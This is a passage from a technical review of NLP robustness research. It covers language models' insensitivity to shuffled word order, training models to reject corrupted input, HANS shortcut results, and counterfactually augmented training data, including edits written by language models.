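Gupta and colleagues designed nine ways to corrupt an example so that its original label no longer applies. Four work on word order: sorting a sentence alphabetically, reversing it, shuffling it, or replacing the hypothesis with a sorted copy of the premise. Four others use the model's gradients to estimate how much each word matters to the prediction. One deletes the less important half of the words, another replaces that half with random words, and a third overwrites it with one of the most important words. The fourth replaces one sentence with a single important word from the other. The last corruption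 uses a crude translation system, trained only on pairs with one label, such as entailment, to turn the premise into ungrammatical text full of phrases typical of that label.

A RoBERTa model with 87.3% accuracy on MNLI kept its original label for 79% of hypotheses when their words were sorted alphabetically, and for 50–69% when half of the words were deleted, replaced or overwritten. Its confidence averaged about 95% on corrupted input and 98% on intact input. Crowd workers, told to reconstruct the sentences as best they could, picked the right label for 77% of intact items and 35% of corrupted ones, where guessing would give 33%.

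Gupta and colleagues tried three general remedies for overconfidence. All three brought the model's confidence on intact MNLI items closer to its accuracy, but the model still gave 80% to 82% of items the same label after the four word-order corruptions, compared with 82% without the remedies.

*UnNatural Language Inference* (Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues, 2021) shuffled both sentences of each pair 100 times, never leaving a word in its original place. On MNLI items that RoBERTa-large had labelled correctly when intact, it also labelled 70.7% of the shuffles correctly, about twice the rate of random guessing. It gave the correct label to at least one shuffle for 98.7% of all MNLI items, compared with 90.6% accuracy on intact items, but this is a weaker measure because random guessing would also get at least one of 100 shuffles right on practically every item.

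They also gave two NLI experts 200 shuffled pairs, chosen from those RoBERTa had labelled correctly. The experts labelled 58% and 38% of them correctly. The 58% is well above chance, so shuffling does not always remove the information needed to label a pair. The crowd workers' 35% is lower partly because it averages over all nine corruptions, including one that leaves a single word.

In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) shuffled the words of one sentence in each item that BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT (a smaller variant of BERT) had labelled correctly. On five tasks, including paraphrase detection and sentiment analysis, the models kept 75% to 90% of their predictions. They did react to scrambling when the task required it. On a sixth task, CoLA, which asks whether a sentence is grammatical, accuracy fell to 51%, about chance, because the models now called most of the sentences unacceptable.

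Pham and colleagues also swapped two nouns, which usually leaves a grammatical sentence with a different meaning. They changed "How long did Phillips manage the Apollo missions?" to "How long did Apollo manage the Phillips missions?", and a RoBERTa model was still 99% confident that the same passage answered it. They traced much of this behaviour to 15 of the model's 144 attention heads, the components that relate words in the input to one another. These heads link similar words in the question and the passage regardless of position. Switching them off reduced accuracy from 100% to 75.5% on items the model had been getting right, while switching off 15 random heads reduced it only to 97.0%. This supports the idea that the undersensitivity comes from using word matching as a shortcut.

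### Information about word order that goes unused

A model might ignore word order because it has no information about it, or because its task rarely requires that information. The evidence mostly supports the second explanation. If it is right, training on scrambled text would only have to make the model use information it already represents.

Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on only shuffled sentences, and it reached about 97% of its usual accuracy on intact MNLI items. A model can therefore do well on MNLI without learning anything about word order from its fine-tuning examples. Word order matters much more for filling in a hidden word, the task on which these models are pre-trained. Feldman, Barak and Peng (2026), in *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity*, found that full scrambling reduced two multilingual models' accuracy on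 this task to nearly zero in all five languages they tested.

Even models pre-trained on shuffled text represent some word order. Earlier researchers had pre-trained versions of RoBERTa on shuffled sentences and found only small losses on GLUE, a collection of standard language tasks that includes MNLI and QQP. In *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022) examined those models with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a frozen model's internal vectors. The probe had to identify which of two words came first in a normal sentence. It was right 80% of the time with the ordinary model's vectors, 72% with those of the model pre-trained on fully shuffled sentences, and 50% with those of a model that received no position information.

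The shuffling had preserved some of the original order. The earlier researchers had shuffled whole words before splitting them into the fragments that RoBERTa reads, so the fragments of a long word stayed together and in order. Short sentences also keep some pairs of neighbouring words by chance.

Ravishankar and colleagues then tried tasks that depend more on who did what to whom. In "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him", readers need the word order to work out who "he" is. On WinoGrande, a large set of such puzzles with two options each, the ordinary model scored 62.9% and the model pre-trained on fully shuffled text scored 55.7%. On ReCoRD, a reading-comprehension test with many easy cues filtered out, their F1 scores were 73.5 and 61.1. On GLUE, the shuffled-text model scored only 3.3 points lower on average. Good GLUE scores after shuffling are therefore better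 evidence about what GLUE tests than about whether language understanding requires word order.

### Three ways to withhold an answer

Gupta and colleagues compared three ways of making a model withhold its answer. Below, p(y | x) is the probability the model gives to label y for input x, and N is the number of ordinary labels.

One is to train the model to be uncertain about corrupted input. The entropy of a prediction,

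H(x) = −Σ p(y | x) log p(y | x),

is zero when all the probability is on one label and reaches its maximum, log N, when the probability is evenly spread. The training loss is

L = L₀ − λ · H̄,

where L₀ is the ordinary loss on intact examples, H̄ is the average entropy on corrupted ones, and λ is 0.1. (Gupta and colleagues print a plus sign before the entropy term, but training minimises the loss, so the term needs a minus sign for entropy to rise.) A prediction of 95%, 2.5% and 2.5% has an entropy of 0.23, and an even three-way split has 1.10. Moving from one to the other on corrupted input lowers the loss by about 0.09.

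A confidence threshold requires no training on corrupted text. The model rejects an input if its highest label probability is below θ. Gupta and colleagues tried values of θ from 1/N to 1 on held-out data, kept those that left accuracy on intact text within 3% of its original value, and chose the one that caught the most corrupted inputs.

The third method adds an "invalid" label to the original N labels and trains the model with the ordinary loss. For this method and the entropy term, Gupta and colleagues took half of the training examples and corrupted each in all nine ways. They sometimes had to use fewer gradient-based corruptions, because too many made the model predict the same class for every input.

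The entropy term alone doesn't make a model reject anything, so they combined it with a threshold. Each cell below gives accuracy on intact text, then the percentage of corrupted inputs rejected. SST-2 is a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative.

| Dataset | Original accuracy | Threshold only | Entropy term and threshold | "Invalid" label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNLI | 87.31 | 83.40 / 57.95 | 86.11 / 89.22 | 85.44 / 97.10 |
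| SNLI | 90.87 | 88.01 / 54.68 | 89.65 / 93.54 | 90.88 / 98.41 |
| QQP | 90.70 | 90.25 / 29.20 | 90.29 / 88.72 | 90.08 / 95.24 |
| SST-2 | 94.04 | 90.37 / 35.79 | 92.66 / 95.41 | 92.78 / 96.35 |

The threshold alone works badly because the untrained model is almost as confident about corrupted text as about intact text. With the "invalid" label, the model catches more than 95% of corrupted inputs on every dataset. Gupta and colleagues summarise the result as robustness without a drop in performance. That holds for SNLI, but accuracy fell by 1.9 points on MNLI and 1.3 points on SST-2. Part of that loss probably comes from the model rejecting intact sentences, which is a mild form of oversensitivity.

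### Recognising one kind of damage

A model that had learned to check whether a sentence makes sense should reject every kind of nonsense. Gupta and colleagues tested this by training models to label one type of corruption "invalid" at a time and measuring how well they detected the others. The table shows the percentage rejected for four of the nine corruptions. "Label-typical gibberish" is the output of the crude translation system.

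| Corruption in training | Shuffled | Half the words deleted | Half the words replaced | Label-typical gibberish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shuffled | 99.6 | 32.9 | 49.5 | 52.3 |
| Half the words deleted | 94.4 | 94.8 | 82.9 | 42.0 |
| Half the words replaced | 49.2 | 19.3 | 99.1 | 65.2 |
| Label-typical gibberish | 21.3 | 58.6 | 76.6 | 98.6 |

Models trained to reject shuffled, sorted or reversed sentences detected the other two kinds almost perfectly, but a model trained on shuffled sentences missed two-thirds of sentences with half their words deleted. Training on deletions transferred better, perhaps because deleting words also breaks up normal pairs of neighbouring words. Training on sorted copies of the premise transferred least, producing a model that detected nearly all such copies but only 0.7% of deletions and 1.0% of random replacements.

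These results favour the less optimistic account of sensitivity training, in which a model learns to detect a particular corruption and treats other inputs as before. Jia and Liang's question-answering model similarly learned to ignore distractors only when they appeared in their usual position.

### Forced Invalidation

Al-Negheimish, Madhyastha and Russo (2023), in *Towards preserving word order importance through FORCED INVALIDATION*, applied the "invalid" label to more tasks and to subtler shuffles. They argue that models should reject scrambled input because it can be ambiguous. On their poster, they give the shuffled question "red more, balls cubes Which do or we shiny have blue and?" The original question could have compared red balls with shiny blue cubes, or red cubes with shiny blue balls. These two questions can have different answers, so a model that answers the shuffled version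 is guessing which one the writer meant.

Forced Invalidation works as follows.

1. Cut a sentence into chunks of one, two or three words, and put the chunks in a random order. The final punctuation stays at the end, and the result only has to differ from the original.
2. Label the result "invalid".
3. Add one such example to the training data for every intact one, with equal shares of the three chunk sizes.
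4. Give the model an output for "invalid" and train it as usual.

Scrambling in three-word chunks is the hardest to detect because most words keep their neighbours. Al-Negheimish and colleagues trained a BERT model on MNLI in this way and tested it on MNLI and on ANLI, which it had not seen in training. The table shows the percentage of items it labelled "invalid".

| Test set | Intact | Premise, 3-word chunks | Premise, single words | Hypothesis, 3-word chunks | Hypothesis, single words |
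| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNLI matched | 1.4 | 94.5 | 99.2 | 94.8 | 99.5 |
| ANLI round 1 | 0.7 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 95.2 | 99.7 |
| ANLI round 2 | 0.5 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 93.9 | 99.1 |
| ANLI round 3 | 1.3 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 94.8 | 98.7 |

Detection transfers to ANLI almost perfectly, with very few false alarms. Scrambled premises are even easier to catch there than in MNLI, probably because they are longer. The median premise has over 50 words in ANLI and 16 in MNLI, so shuffling an ANLI premise separates many more pairs of neighbouring words. The method also worked on an Arabic NLI dataset and on DROP, a dataset of paragraphs with questions that often require counting or arithmetic. On DROP, each of three models rejected at least 94.6% of scrambled questions and 99.0% of scrambled paragraphs.

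The least successful case was SWAG, where a model chooses the most plausible of four endings to a short description. Al-Negheimish and colleagues added a fifth option, "is invalid", during training and removed it for the test. Accuracy fell to near chance when the endings were scrambled, as they wanted, but hardly changed when the opening sentence was scrambled. They point out that a model can choose the right ending for 60% of the items without seeing the opening sentence, so scrambling it removes little that the model needs. The model may also have learned to prefer the fifth option when the opening was scrambled, while still ranking the four real endings as before. In either case, the training had not made the model depend on the opening sentence.

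Two attempts to teach models sensitivity to word order before the main task had different results. Pham and colleagues first trained RoBERTa to tell real sentences from ones with two words swapped, then replaced the output layer and trained it on the main task. On shuffled items that a standard model would mostly still get right, accuracy fell from 80.8% to 64.0% for textual entailment and from 87.7% to 77.1% for QQP. These falls are improvements, because the goal was for models to stop answering shuffled items. Al-Negheimish and colleagues trained BERT to separate intact from shuffled Wikipedia sentences, then used it inside a DROP model with no "invalid" output. That model still gave scrambled questions the same answers as intact ones. They conclude that an explicit way to flag bad input helps. The two experiments also used different tasks and different text for the first stage, so comparing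 them doesn't prove this.

### Answering intact questions on new datasets

The ANLI results above show that a model can recognise scrambled text from a new source, but better OOD generalisation would mean more correct answers on ANLI's intact items. In the most direct test of this, Sinha and colleagues trained RoBERTa on MNLI with an entropy term much like the one above, using one shuffled pair for each intact pair, and then tested it on SNLI and ANLI.

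| Test set | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Items with any of 100 shuffles labelled correctly, before | The same, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNLI matched | 90.5 | 90.8 | 98.4 | 32.8 |
| MNLI mismatched | 90.1 | 90.3 | 98.5 | 32.9 |
| SNLI test | 88.2 | 88.8 | 98.3 | 32.9 |
| ANLI round 1 | 45.6 | 47.0 | 89.0 | 33.3 |
| ANLI round 2 | 27.1 | 25.8 | 88.0 | 33.3 |
| ANLI round 3 | 26.8 | 24.3 | 89.2 | 33.4 |

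The training greatly changed how the model treats scrambled text. A third is about as low as the last column can reasonably go, though Sinha and colleagues see room for improvement because it isn't close to zero. To score zero, a model would have to identify the right label for each item and avoid it. A model that guessed at random for each shuffle would get at least one of the 100 right on almost every item. The trained model probably gives every shuffled pair the same label, which would be right on about a third of the items because each label is correct for about a third.

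Accuracy on intact text hardly changed. It rose slightly on SNLI and the first round of ANLI, and fell slightly on the other two rounds. The average over the three ANLI rounds went from 33.2% to 32.4%. Each round has only 1,000 to 1,200 items, so changes of one or two points could easily be noise. If insensitivity to scrambling and failure on ANLI shared a cause that this training removed, such a large drop in insensitivity should have come with a visible gain on ANLI.

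Pham and colleagues are more optimistic and conclude that greater sensitivity to word order directly improves performance. Averaged over five runs, scores rose by 0.06 to 0.14 points on three GLUE tasks and SQuAD2.0, and by 1.0 point on RTE, a small textual-entailment dataset. Accuracy on SST-2 fell by 0.28 points. RTE has 277 test items in this setting, so one point is about three items. All these tests come from the same datasets as the training examples, so they don't measure OOD generalisation.

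### The gain on HANS

The best evidence that rejection training weakens a shortcut comes from HANS, which has three categories of sentence pair. In the lexical-overlap category, the hypothesis reuses the premise's words, such as "The doctor paid the actor" from "The doctor was paid by the actor". In the subsequence category, it is an unbroken stretch of the premise, such as "The actor danced" from "The doctor near the actor danced". In the constituent category, it is a complete grammatical unit of the premise, such as "The artist slept" from "If the artist slept, the actor ran". None of these example hypotheses follows from its premise, but each category also includes pairs in which the hypothesis does follow.

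Al-Negheimish and colleagues compared BERT models trained on MNLI with and without Forced Invalidation. The table gives accuracy in two of the categories.

| Category | Correct label | Standard training | Forced Invalidation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subsequence | Entailment | 99.92 | 99.56 |
| Subsequence | Non-entailment | 0.58 | 38.14 |
| Constituent | Entailment | 100.00 | 99.60 |
| Constituent | Non-entailment | 2.66 | 11.48 |

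They also report that accuracy in the lexical-overlap category improved on non-entailed pairs but unexpectedly fell on entailed pairs. They suggest the model may have stopped using the shortcut, which would have helped it on the entailed pairs.

The large subsequence gain is probably not an accident of one training run. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) reports that accuracy on non-entailed lexical-overlap pairs ranged from 5% to 55% across repeated training runs of the same BERT model. Accuracy on the other HANS categories was fairly stable, so a 38-point improvement on subsequence pairs is less likely to be due to chance than the same improvement on lexical-overlap pairs would be. However, the retrained model still gets most non-entailed pairs wrong in both categories of the table, which is worse than random guessing.

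A bigger problem is that Al-Negheimish and colleagues do not state how they scored "invalid" answers on HANS. HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so researchers count a model's neutral and contradiction answers as non-entailment, as *SesameBERT* (2019) explains. A model trained with Forced Invalidation can also answer "invalid". If Al-Negheimish and colleagues counted that answer as non-entailment, the model could have gained points by rejecting sentences it had no reason to reject.

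This could happen in at least two ways. Shuffling "The lawyer thanked the judge" can produce "The judge thanked the lawyer", a grammatical sentence that Forced Invalidation would label "invalid". A model that learned from such examples might reject reordered words on HANS without working out who thanked whom. The model might also mistake an unfamiliar construction for a scrambled one, since HANS contains constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as passives and sentences beginning with "Probably", according to *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022). The near-perfect accuracy on entailed pairs in the table means the model rarely rejects those pairs, but the non-entailed pairs use different constructions, which it could reject more often. Removing the "invalid" option at test time, as Tran and colleagues did with "unanswerable", would show whether either is happening.

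Raising non-entailment accuracy on HANS doesn't require training on word order either. *Using Focal Loss to Fight Shallow Heuristics* (2022) reports results for BERT trained on MNLI with focal loss, which multiplies the usual loss on each example by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability the model gives the correct label. Examples that the model already gets right with high confidence therefore contribute very little to the loss. With γ = 5, accuracy on non-entailed lexical-overlap pairs rose from 7.2% to 23.9%, while accuracy on entailed ones fell from 99.1% to 90.9%. Forced Invalidation also raised accuracy on the non-entailed pairs and lowered it on the entailed ones.

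Gupta and colleagues also tried focal loss, with γ = 2, as one of three remedies for overconfidence. It barely changed how often RoBERTa predicted the same label after the text was scrambled. The models and settings differ, but together the results suggest that a model can improve on HANS without becoming much more sensitive to scrambling.

HANS may also exaggerate how much models rely on word overlap. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* compares non-entailed pairs from HANS with pairs from MNLI in which more than 80% of the hypothesis's words appear in the premise. Models trained on MNLI got 56.2% of the HANS pairs right and 93.6% of the MNLI ones. Some of the failures on HANS therefore come from unfamiliar grammar rather than from a fixed rule that shared words mean entailment.

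### Synonyms, typos and well-formed changes

Neither Gupta and colleagues nor Al-Negheimish and colleagues attacked their retrained models with synonyms or typos, so their experiments don't show whether learning to reject scrambled text makes a model easier or harder to attack. The answer would depend partly on how rejections are scored. If any output other than the correct label counts as a successful attack, the "invalid" output gives the attacker another way to succeed. Instead of changing the model's answer from entailment to neutral, the attacker can look for a synonym or typo that makes the model reject a good sentence. If a rejection counts as a safe outcome, perhaps because a person then checks the input, rejecting attacked sentences would make the model look more robust.

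There is some reason to expect false rejections. The model that Gupta and colleagues trained only on shuffled sentences also rejected about half of the sentences in which half the words had been replaced with random ones. It had therefore become somewhat sensitive to odd words, which synonym attacks often produce. Confidence thresholds are more directly vulnerable because many synonym attacks lower the correct label's probability step by step, and that probability will usually fall below the threshold before another label overtakes it. An attacker may therefore need fewer edits to cause a rejection than a wrong answer. However, the Forced Invalidation model rejected at most 1.4% of intact MNLI and ANLI items in the table above, so it rarely rejects ordinary unfamiliar text.

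Rejection training also helps little against antonym swaps or Pham and colleagues' noun swaps, because it teaches models to detect broken sentences and these swaps leave sentences well formed.

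## Training on minimal edits that flip the label

Scrambled text has no correct answer, but some edits keep a text readable and change its correct answer. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, built training sets from such edits. They gave people a text and its label, and asked them to rewrite the text so that another label became correct, keeping it coherent and making no unnecessary changes. A model then trains on both versions. Researchers call the combined set counterfactually augmented data, because each edit shows how the text might have read if its label had been different. This is sensitivity training in which the model learns to give a new answer instead of "no answer" or "invalid".

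*SALAD* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reprints an example in which an editor made a negative film review positive. The reviewer called the film "Long, boring, blasphemous" and added, "Never have I been so glad to see ending credits roll." The editor changed the opening to "Long, fascinating, soulful" and replaced "glad" with "sad". "Long" and "credits" now appear once in each version, so they no longer help to predict the label. A model that only counts cheerful and gloomy words gets the second sentence wrong in both versions, because "glad" appears in the negative review and "sad" in the positive one.

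### Accuracy on edited text

Kaushik and colleagues drew 2,500 film reviews from IMDb, half of them positive, and recruited editors through a crowdsourcing site. They ended up with 1,707 pairs of reviews for training and 488 for testing. For NLI they drew 2,500 sentence pairs from SNLI. Editors changed the premise alone and the hypothesis alone, once for each of the two other labels, so every pair had four edited versions. Other workers checked the new labels. The NLI training set contained about 1,670 original pairs and 6,664 edited ones.

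The first table shows accuracy on original reviews, then on edited reviews. The SVM (support vector machine) is a simple classifier that uses word frequencies and ignores word order.

| Training reviews | SVM | BERT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,700 originals | 80.0 / 51.0 | 87.4 / 82.2 |
| 3,400 originals | 85.1 / 54.3 | 90.2 / 86.1 |
| 1,700 originals and 1,700 edits | 83.7 / 87.3 | 88.5 / 95.1 |

The second shows BERT's accuracy on NLI.

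| Training pairs | Original pairs | Premise edited | Hypothesis edited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,670 originals | 72.2 | 39.7 | 59.5 |
| 8,300 originals | 77.8 | 44.6 | 66.1 |
| 500,000 originals | 90.4 | 54.3 | 74.3 |
| 8,300 originals and edits | 73.5 | 64.6 | 69.6 |

The SVM did no better than guessing on edited reviews. BERT lost only five points on edited reviews but over 30 on NLI pairs with an edited premise, and even training on 500,000 original pairs did not close that gap. Premise edits are hard because a model can often guess an SNLI label from the hypothesis alone, and these edits change the label without changing the hypothesis. Adding edits to the training data removed much of this shortcut. A classifier that saw only hypotheses scored 60.2% on original pairs after training on 8,300 originals, but 44.0% after training on a mix of originals and edits of the same size. Always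 choosing the most common label would score 34.7%.

High accuracy on edited text does not by itself show better generalisation, because the same pool of editors wrote the training and test edits under the same instructions. BERT distinguished edited reviews from originals 77.3% of the time, so the edits have a recognisable style that a model could exploit.

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) uses small edits for testing instead of training. A contrast set is a group of inputs close to a test item, each with its own correct label. A model is consistent only if it gets every member right. If a model gives the same answer to a review and an edited version with the opposite label, it scores 50% on accuracy but zero on consistency. This makes consistency a good measure of undersensitivity.

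### Tests on other kinds of review

Kaushik and colleagues also tested their film-review models on Amazon product reviews, tweets and Yelp reviews. To keep the amount of training data equal, they compared models trained on 3,400 original reviews with models trained on 1,700 originals and their 1,700 edited versions. Training on the edits gave higher accuracy in 14 of 15 comparisons, across five kinds of model.

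*Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues, 2020) repeated the comparison on test sets with equal numbers of positive and negative items, unlike the first tests. Each cell below gives accuracy after training on originals only, then after training on originals and edits. Naive Bayes is another simple word-counting classifier.

| Test data | Naive Bayes, first tests | Naive Bayes, balanced tests | BERT, first tests | BERT, balanced tests |
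| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | 66.9 / 82.6 | 74.3 / 78.6 | 80.0 / 85.1 | 80.0 / 83.3 |
| Twitter | 64.6 / 73.9 | 63.7 / 72.4 | 79.3 / 82.9 | 72.6 / 82.8 |
| Yelp | 77.5 / 89.6 | 82.3 / 86.3 | 85.3 / 89.4 | 84.3 / 86.6 |

The gains for Naive Bayes on Amazon and Yelp shrank by about two-thirds or more, so much of the original improvement probably came from the mix of labels in the test sets. But the edits still helped in all 12 balanced comparisons, which covered four kinds of model. This is good evidence that sensitivity training can improve OOD generalisation, at least for sentiment.

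The quality of the edits mattered. The later paper also tested reviews that four style-transfer systems had flipped automatically. These systems try to change a text's sentiment while keeping its content. Training on originals and these automatic edits beat training on the same number of originals in only eight of 48 comparisons.

### How an edit removes a shortcut

Kaushik and colleagues explain the benefit with a small linear model. Suppose a film's genre, z, influences both the opinions in a review, x₁, and the words that merely indicate genre, x₂. Only the opinions determine the label, y. With every coefficient set to 1 for simplicity,

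x₁ = z + u₁, x₂ = z + u₂, y = x₁ + u₃,

where z and the u terms are independent and have variance 1. A regression that measures x₁ perfectly gives it a weight of 1 and gives x₂ a weight of 0. But real models measure opinions imperfectly. If the model sees x₁ with a random error of variance s, the best weights are

3/(3 + 2s) for x₁ and s/(3 + 2s) for x₂.

With s = 1, these are 0.6 and 0.2. The genre words now get some weight because they help the model estimate an opinion it measures badly.

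An editor who flips a review's opinion without changing its genre breaks the link between x₁ and z. The genre words then have no relation to the label, and their weight falls to zero however large the error is. Linear models trained on the original reviews treated "horror" as negative and "romantic" as positive, and training on the original and edited reviews together removed both associations.

If this account is right, the words that editors changed should matter most on new data. To test this, Kaushik and colleagues replaced words in the training reviews with random ones. When they replaced all the words that editors had changed, the SVM's accuracy fell by about 11 points on IMDb and 28.7 on Yelp. When they replaced the words that editors had left alone, it fell by about 10 points on IMDb but rose by 1.5 on Yelp. BERT's accuracy on Yelp fell by 31.4 points in the first case and 13.6 in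 the second. The pattern did not appear for words that a model's attention or gradients marked as important, which suggests that the editors identified something the automatic methods missed.

### No gain over ordinary data on NLI

The first paper's NLI tests used only original and edited SNLI pairs. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, used MNLI to test how models trained on the same edits handle new sources. They trained RoBERTa on one of three sets:

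- all 8,300 originals and edits;
- 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, in five different random samples;
- the 1,700 originals alone.

Models trained on the edits did better on MNLI than models trained on the 1,700 originals, but no better than models trained on 8,300 ordinary pairs. Some later experiments make only the first, weaker comparison. In *Truth or Twist?* (2025), for example, one model trains on 500 originals and their edits, while the baseline trains on the 500 originals alone. A gain in that set-up could come from the extra text rather than from anything specific to the edits.

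Minimal edits also add less variety than new examples. The edited set contained 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set of the same size. Huang and colleagues argue that there is no obvious reason to collect edits as training data if an edit takes as long to write as a new example.

They also tested the models on pairs with "and false is not true" added to the hypothesis. The phrase doesn't change the label, but SNLI models tend to associate negation words such as "not" with contradiction. The models trained on edits did worse on these pairs than both other groups, including the one with a fifth as much data. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, found the same effect with equal amounts of data. Accuracy was 49.6% after training on edits and 57.5% after training on ordinary pairs. On natural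 MNLI pairs whose hypothesis contains a negation word but doesn't contradict the premise, accuracy was 55.7% and 63.3%, respectively.

Joshi and He traced this to the editors. Hypotheses with a negation word were labelled "contradiction" more often in the edited data than in the originals. The edits had strengthened this shortcut and made the model oversensitive, as the trade-off account predicts. Because the cause was a habit of these editors, other sets of label-changing edits may not have the same effect.

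### Two relevant features, only one edited

Joshi and He attribute the disappointing results mainly to editors changing too few of the features that determine the label. In their example, the premise is that a woman stands next to her two children, who are eating a pizza, and the hypothesis is that the two children are eating something. An editor can make the hypothesis contradict the premise by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". If every editor changes the verb, the edits don't train the model to use the number.

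A small version of their linear model shows why this can be worse than having no edits. Give each hypothesis a score for whether its verb fits the premise, another for whether its number fits, and a third for some shortcut. In the original data, all three scores average +1 for entailment and −1 for contradiction, with independent random variation of variance 1. Editors then flip the label by changing only the verb. The average scores are:

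| Example | Label | Verb | Number | Shortcut |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original entailment | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Its edit | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Original contradiction | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Its edit | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |

A least-squares model trained on the originals alone gives each score a weight of 1/4. When trained on all four rows, it gives the verb a weight of 1/2 and the number and the shortcut a weight of zero, because those two are now unrelated to the label. The edits stop the model from relying on the shortcut, as Kaushik and colleagues predict, but they also stop it from relying on the number.

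If the verb and number in a test hypothesis both fit and the shortcut score is zero, both models give it a total of +1/2, which means entailment. Changing "two" to "three" turns the number score from +1 to −1. The first model's total falls to zero, so it is at least undecided. The second model's total stays at +1/2 and it still answers "entailment", because training on one kind of edit has made it less sensitive to another.

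Joshi and He prove that a model trained on such incomplete edits can have a larger error on new data than one trained without edits. In the case they analyse, this happens when the edited features carry less than about 77% of the meaningful signal, measured by the squared average scores. Their stated assumptions seem to give 50% instead, because the edited and unedited features vary together, since both follow the label. Under either threshold, the edits could easily increase error if editors favour one easy change.

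They then sorted the SNLI edits by type and trained RoBERTa on one type at a time. Each training set had 700 originals and their edits, for a total of 1,400 examples. The baseline was trained on 1,400 ordinary pairs. The columns show accuracy on different types of test edit.

| Training data | Words replaced | Words inserted | Numbers changed | Negation changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary SNLI | 75.2 | 74.9 | 74.4 | 69.3 |
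| Words replaced | 79.7 | 68.6 | 69.9 | 66.0 |
| Words inserted | 67.8 | 79.3 | 66.3 | 55.0 |
| Phrases replaced | 77.1 | 76.4 | 71.3 | 66.8 |

Training on replaced or inserted words helped on the same type of edit but hurt on every other type shown. Phrase replacement transferred better, probably because it includes many kinds of change.

Results were more encouraging on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about passages, where training on replaced words improved accuracy on four other types of edit by 1.7 to 11.8 points. Only 683 of the 9,427 training examples were edits, so the model could still learn about other features from the rest. But training on negation edits slightly lowered accuracy on replaced words and phrases.

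Joshi and He found that, with the total fixed at 1,400 examples, accuracy on MNLI rose as they included more types of edit, and the full mixture beat ordinary SNLI data. With more than about 2,000 examples, ordinary data was better, which fits Huang and colleagues' null result with 8,300 examples. Stronger pre-training also reduced the benefit of edits. BERT scored 60.2% on MNLI with edits and 59.7% with ordinary data, while RoBERTa scored 70.0% with edits and 73.8% with ordinary data.

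The same argument may explain why edits helped more on film reviews than on NLI. A reviewer usually expresses an opinion in several places, so an editor has to change many of the words that determine the label, whereas changing one word is often enough to flip an NLI label.

### Edits written by language models

Language models make edits much cheaper and could also make them more varied. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) allowed larger changes than a minimal edit, and in some settings its generated reviews were better training data for sentiment than human edits.

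Bae and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini edit the original IMDb reviews and SNLI pairs from Kaushik and colleagues' dataset to flip their labels. They compared these edits with human edits and with label-preserving copies, made either by small random changes, such as synonym swaps and deletions, or by asking a language model to rephrase the text. The table shows RoBERTa's average accuracy on four new sources of sentiment data and on two difficult subsets of MNLI.

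| Added to the originals | Sentiment, new sources | Difficult MNLI pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 85.6 | 73.6 |
| Small random changes, same label | 90.4 | 71.0 |
| Rephrased copies, same label | 89.6 | 74.0 |
| Human edits, new label | 88.9 | 71.6 |
| GPT edits, new label | 89.6 | 68.8 |
| GPT edits and label-preserving copies | 92.2 | 74.5 |

The sentiment results weaken the case that the gains come from flipping the label. Human edits raised accuracy by 3.3 points over the originals alone, but small random changes, which add about the same number of reviews, raised it by 4.8. The effect of the human edits also varied by dataset, with accuracy rising from 79.4% to 88.7% on SST-2 and from 73.0% to 80.7% on tweets, but falling by 2.7 points on Yelp.

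On NLI, adding either human or GPT edits to the baseline's training set lowered accuracy. Edits from *CORE* (2022), which retrieves related text and has GPT-3 edit it, lowered it more, to 62.8%.

The last row is Bae and colleagues' full method. It adds copies of the originals in which a placeholder replaces a few words that barely affect the label, such as "the". A second term in the loss pulls the model's internal representation of each original towards its label-preserving copy and away from its label-flipped copy. This combination of sensitivity and invariance training worked better than GPT edits alone on both tasks, though on MNLI it beat training on the originals alone by less than a point. The method also changes the loss and the amount of data, so the balance between the two kinds of edit may not explain all of the improvement.

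More recent work shows the same difference between tasks. *iFlip* (2026) has a language model revise a text repeatedly until a classifier's prediction changes. Adding edits from OLMo2-7B, a small open model, to the training data raised BERT's accuracy on IMDb from 77.9% to between 87.9% and 93.1%, depending on the feedback the language model received. Human edits raised it to 92.7%. The baseline trained only on the originals, so some of this gain probably comes from having more data.

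Despite that advantage, training on the system's edits of SNLI premises lowered NLI accuracy. Accuracy fell from 40.9% to between 37.4% and 40.4% on original pairs, and from 33.4% to between 27.0% and 33.0% on pairs with human-edited premises. Training on human edits raised accuracy on the human-edited pairs to 50.9%. Bad labels are one likely reason for the losses. The language model's premise edits changed the classifier's answer only 56% to 66% of the time, so many of them may not have changed the meaning as intended. The baseline was also barely above chance, which makes small differences hard to interpret.

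In *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026), training on generated edits made models less accurate on human-edited English NLI pairs but more accurate on Arabic, Hindi and Swahili ones. It generally helped in all languages on SIB200, a topic-classification dataset. The number of edits can also matter. In *CREST* (2023), adding generated edits equal to 4% of the IMDb training set improved accuracy on every new dataset, and by more than human edits did. But accuracy on new datasets began to fall when the share reached 85%.

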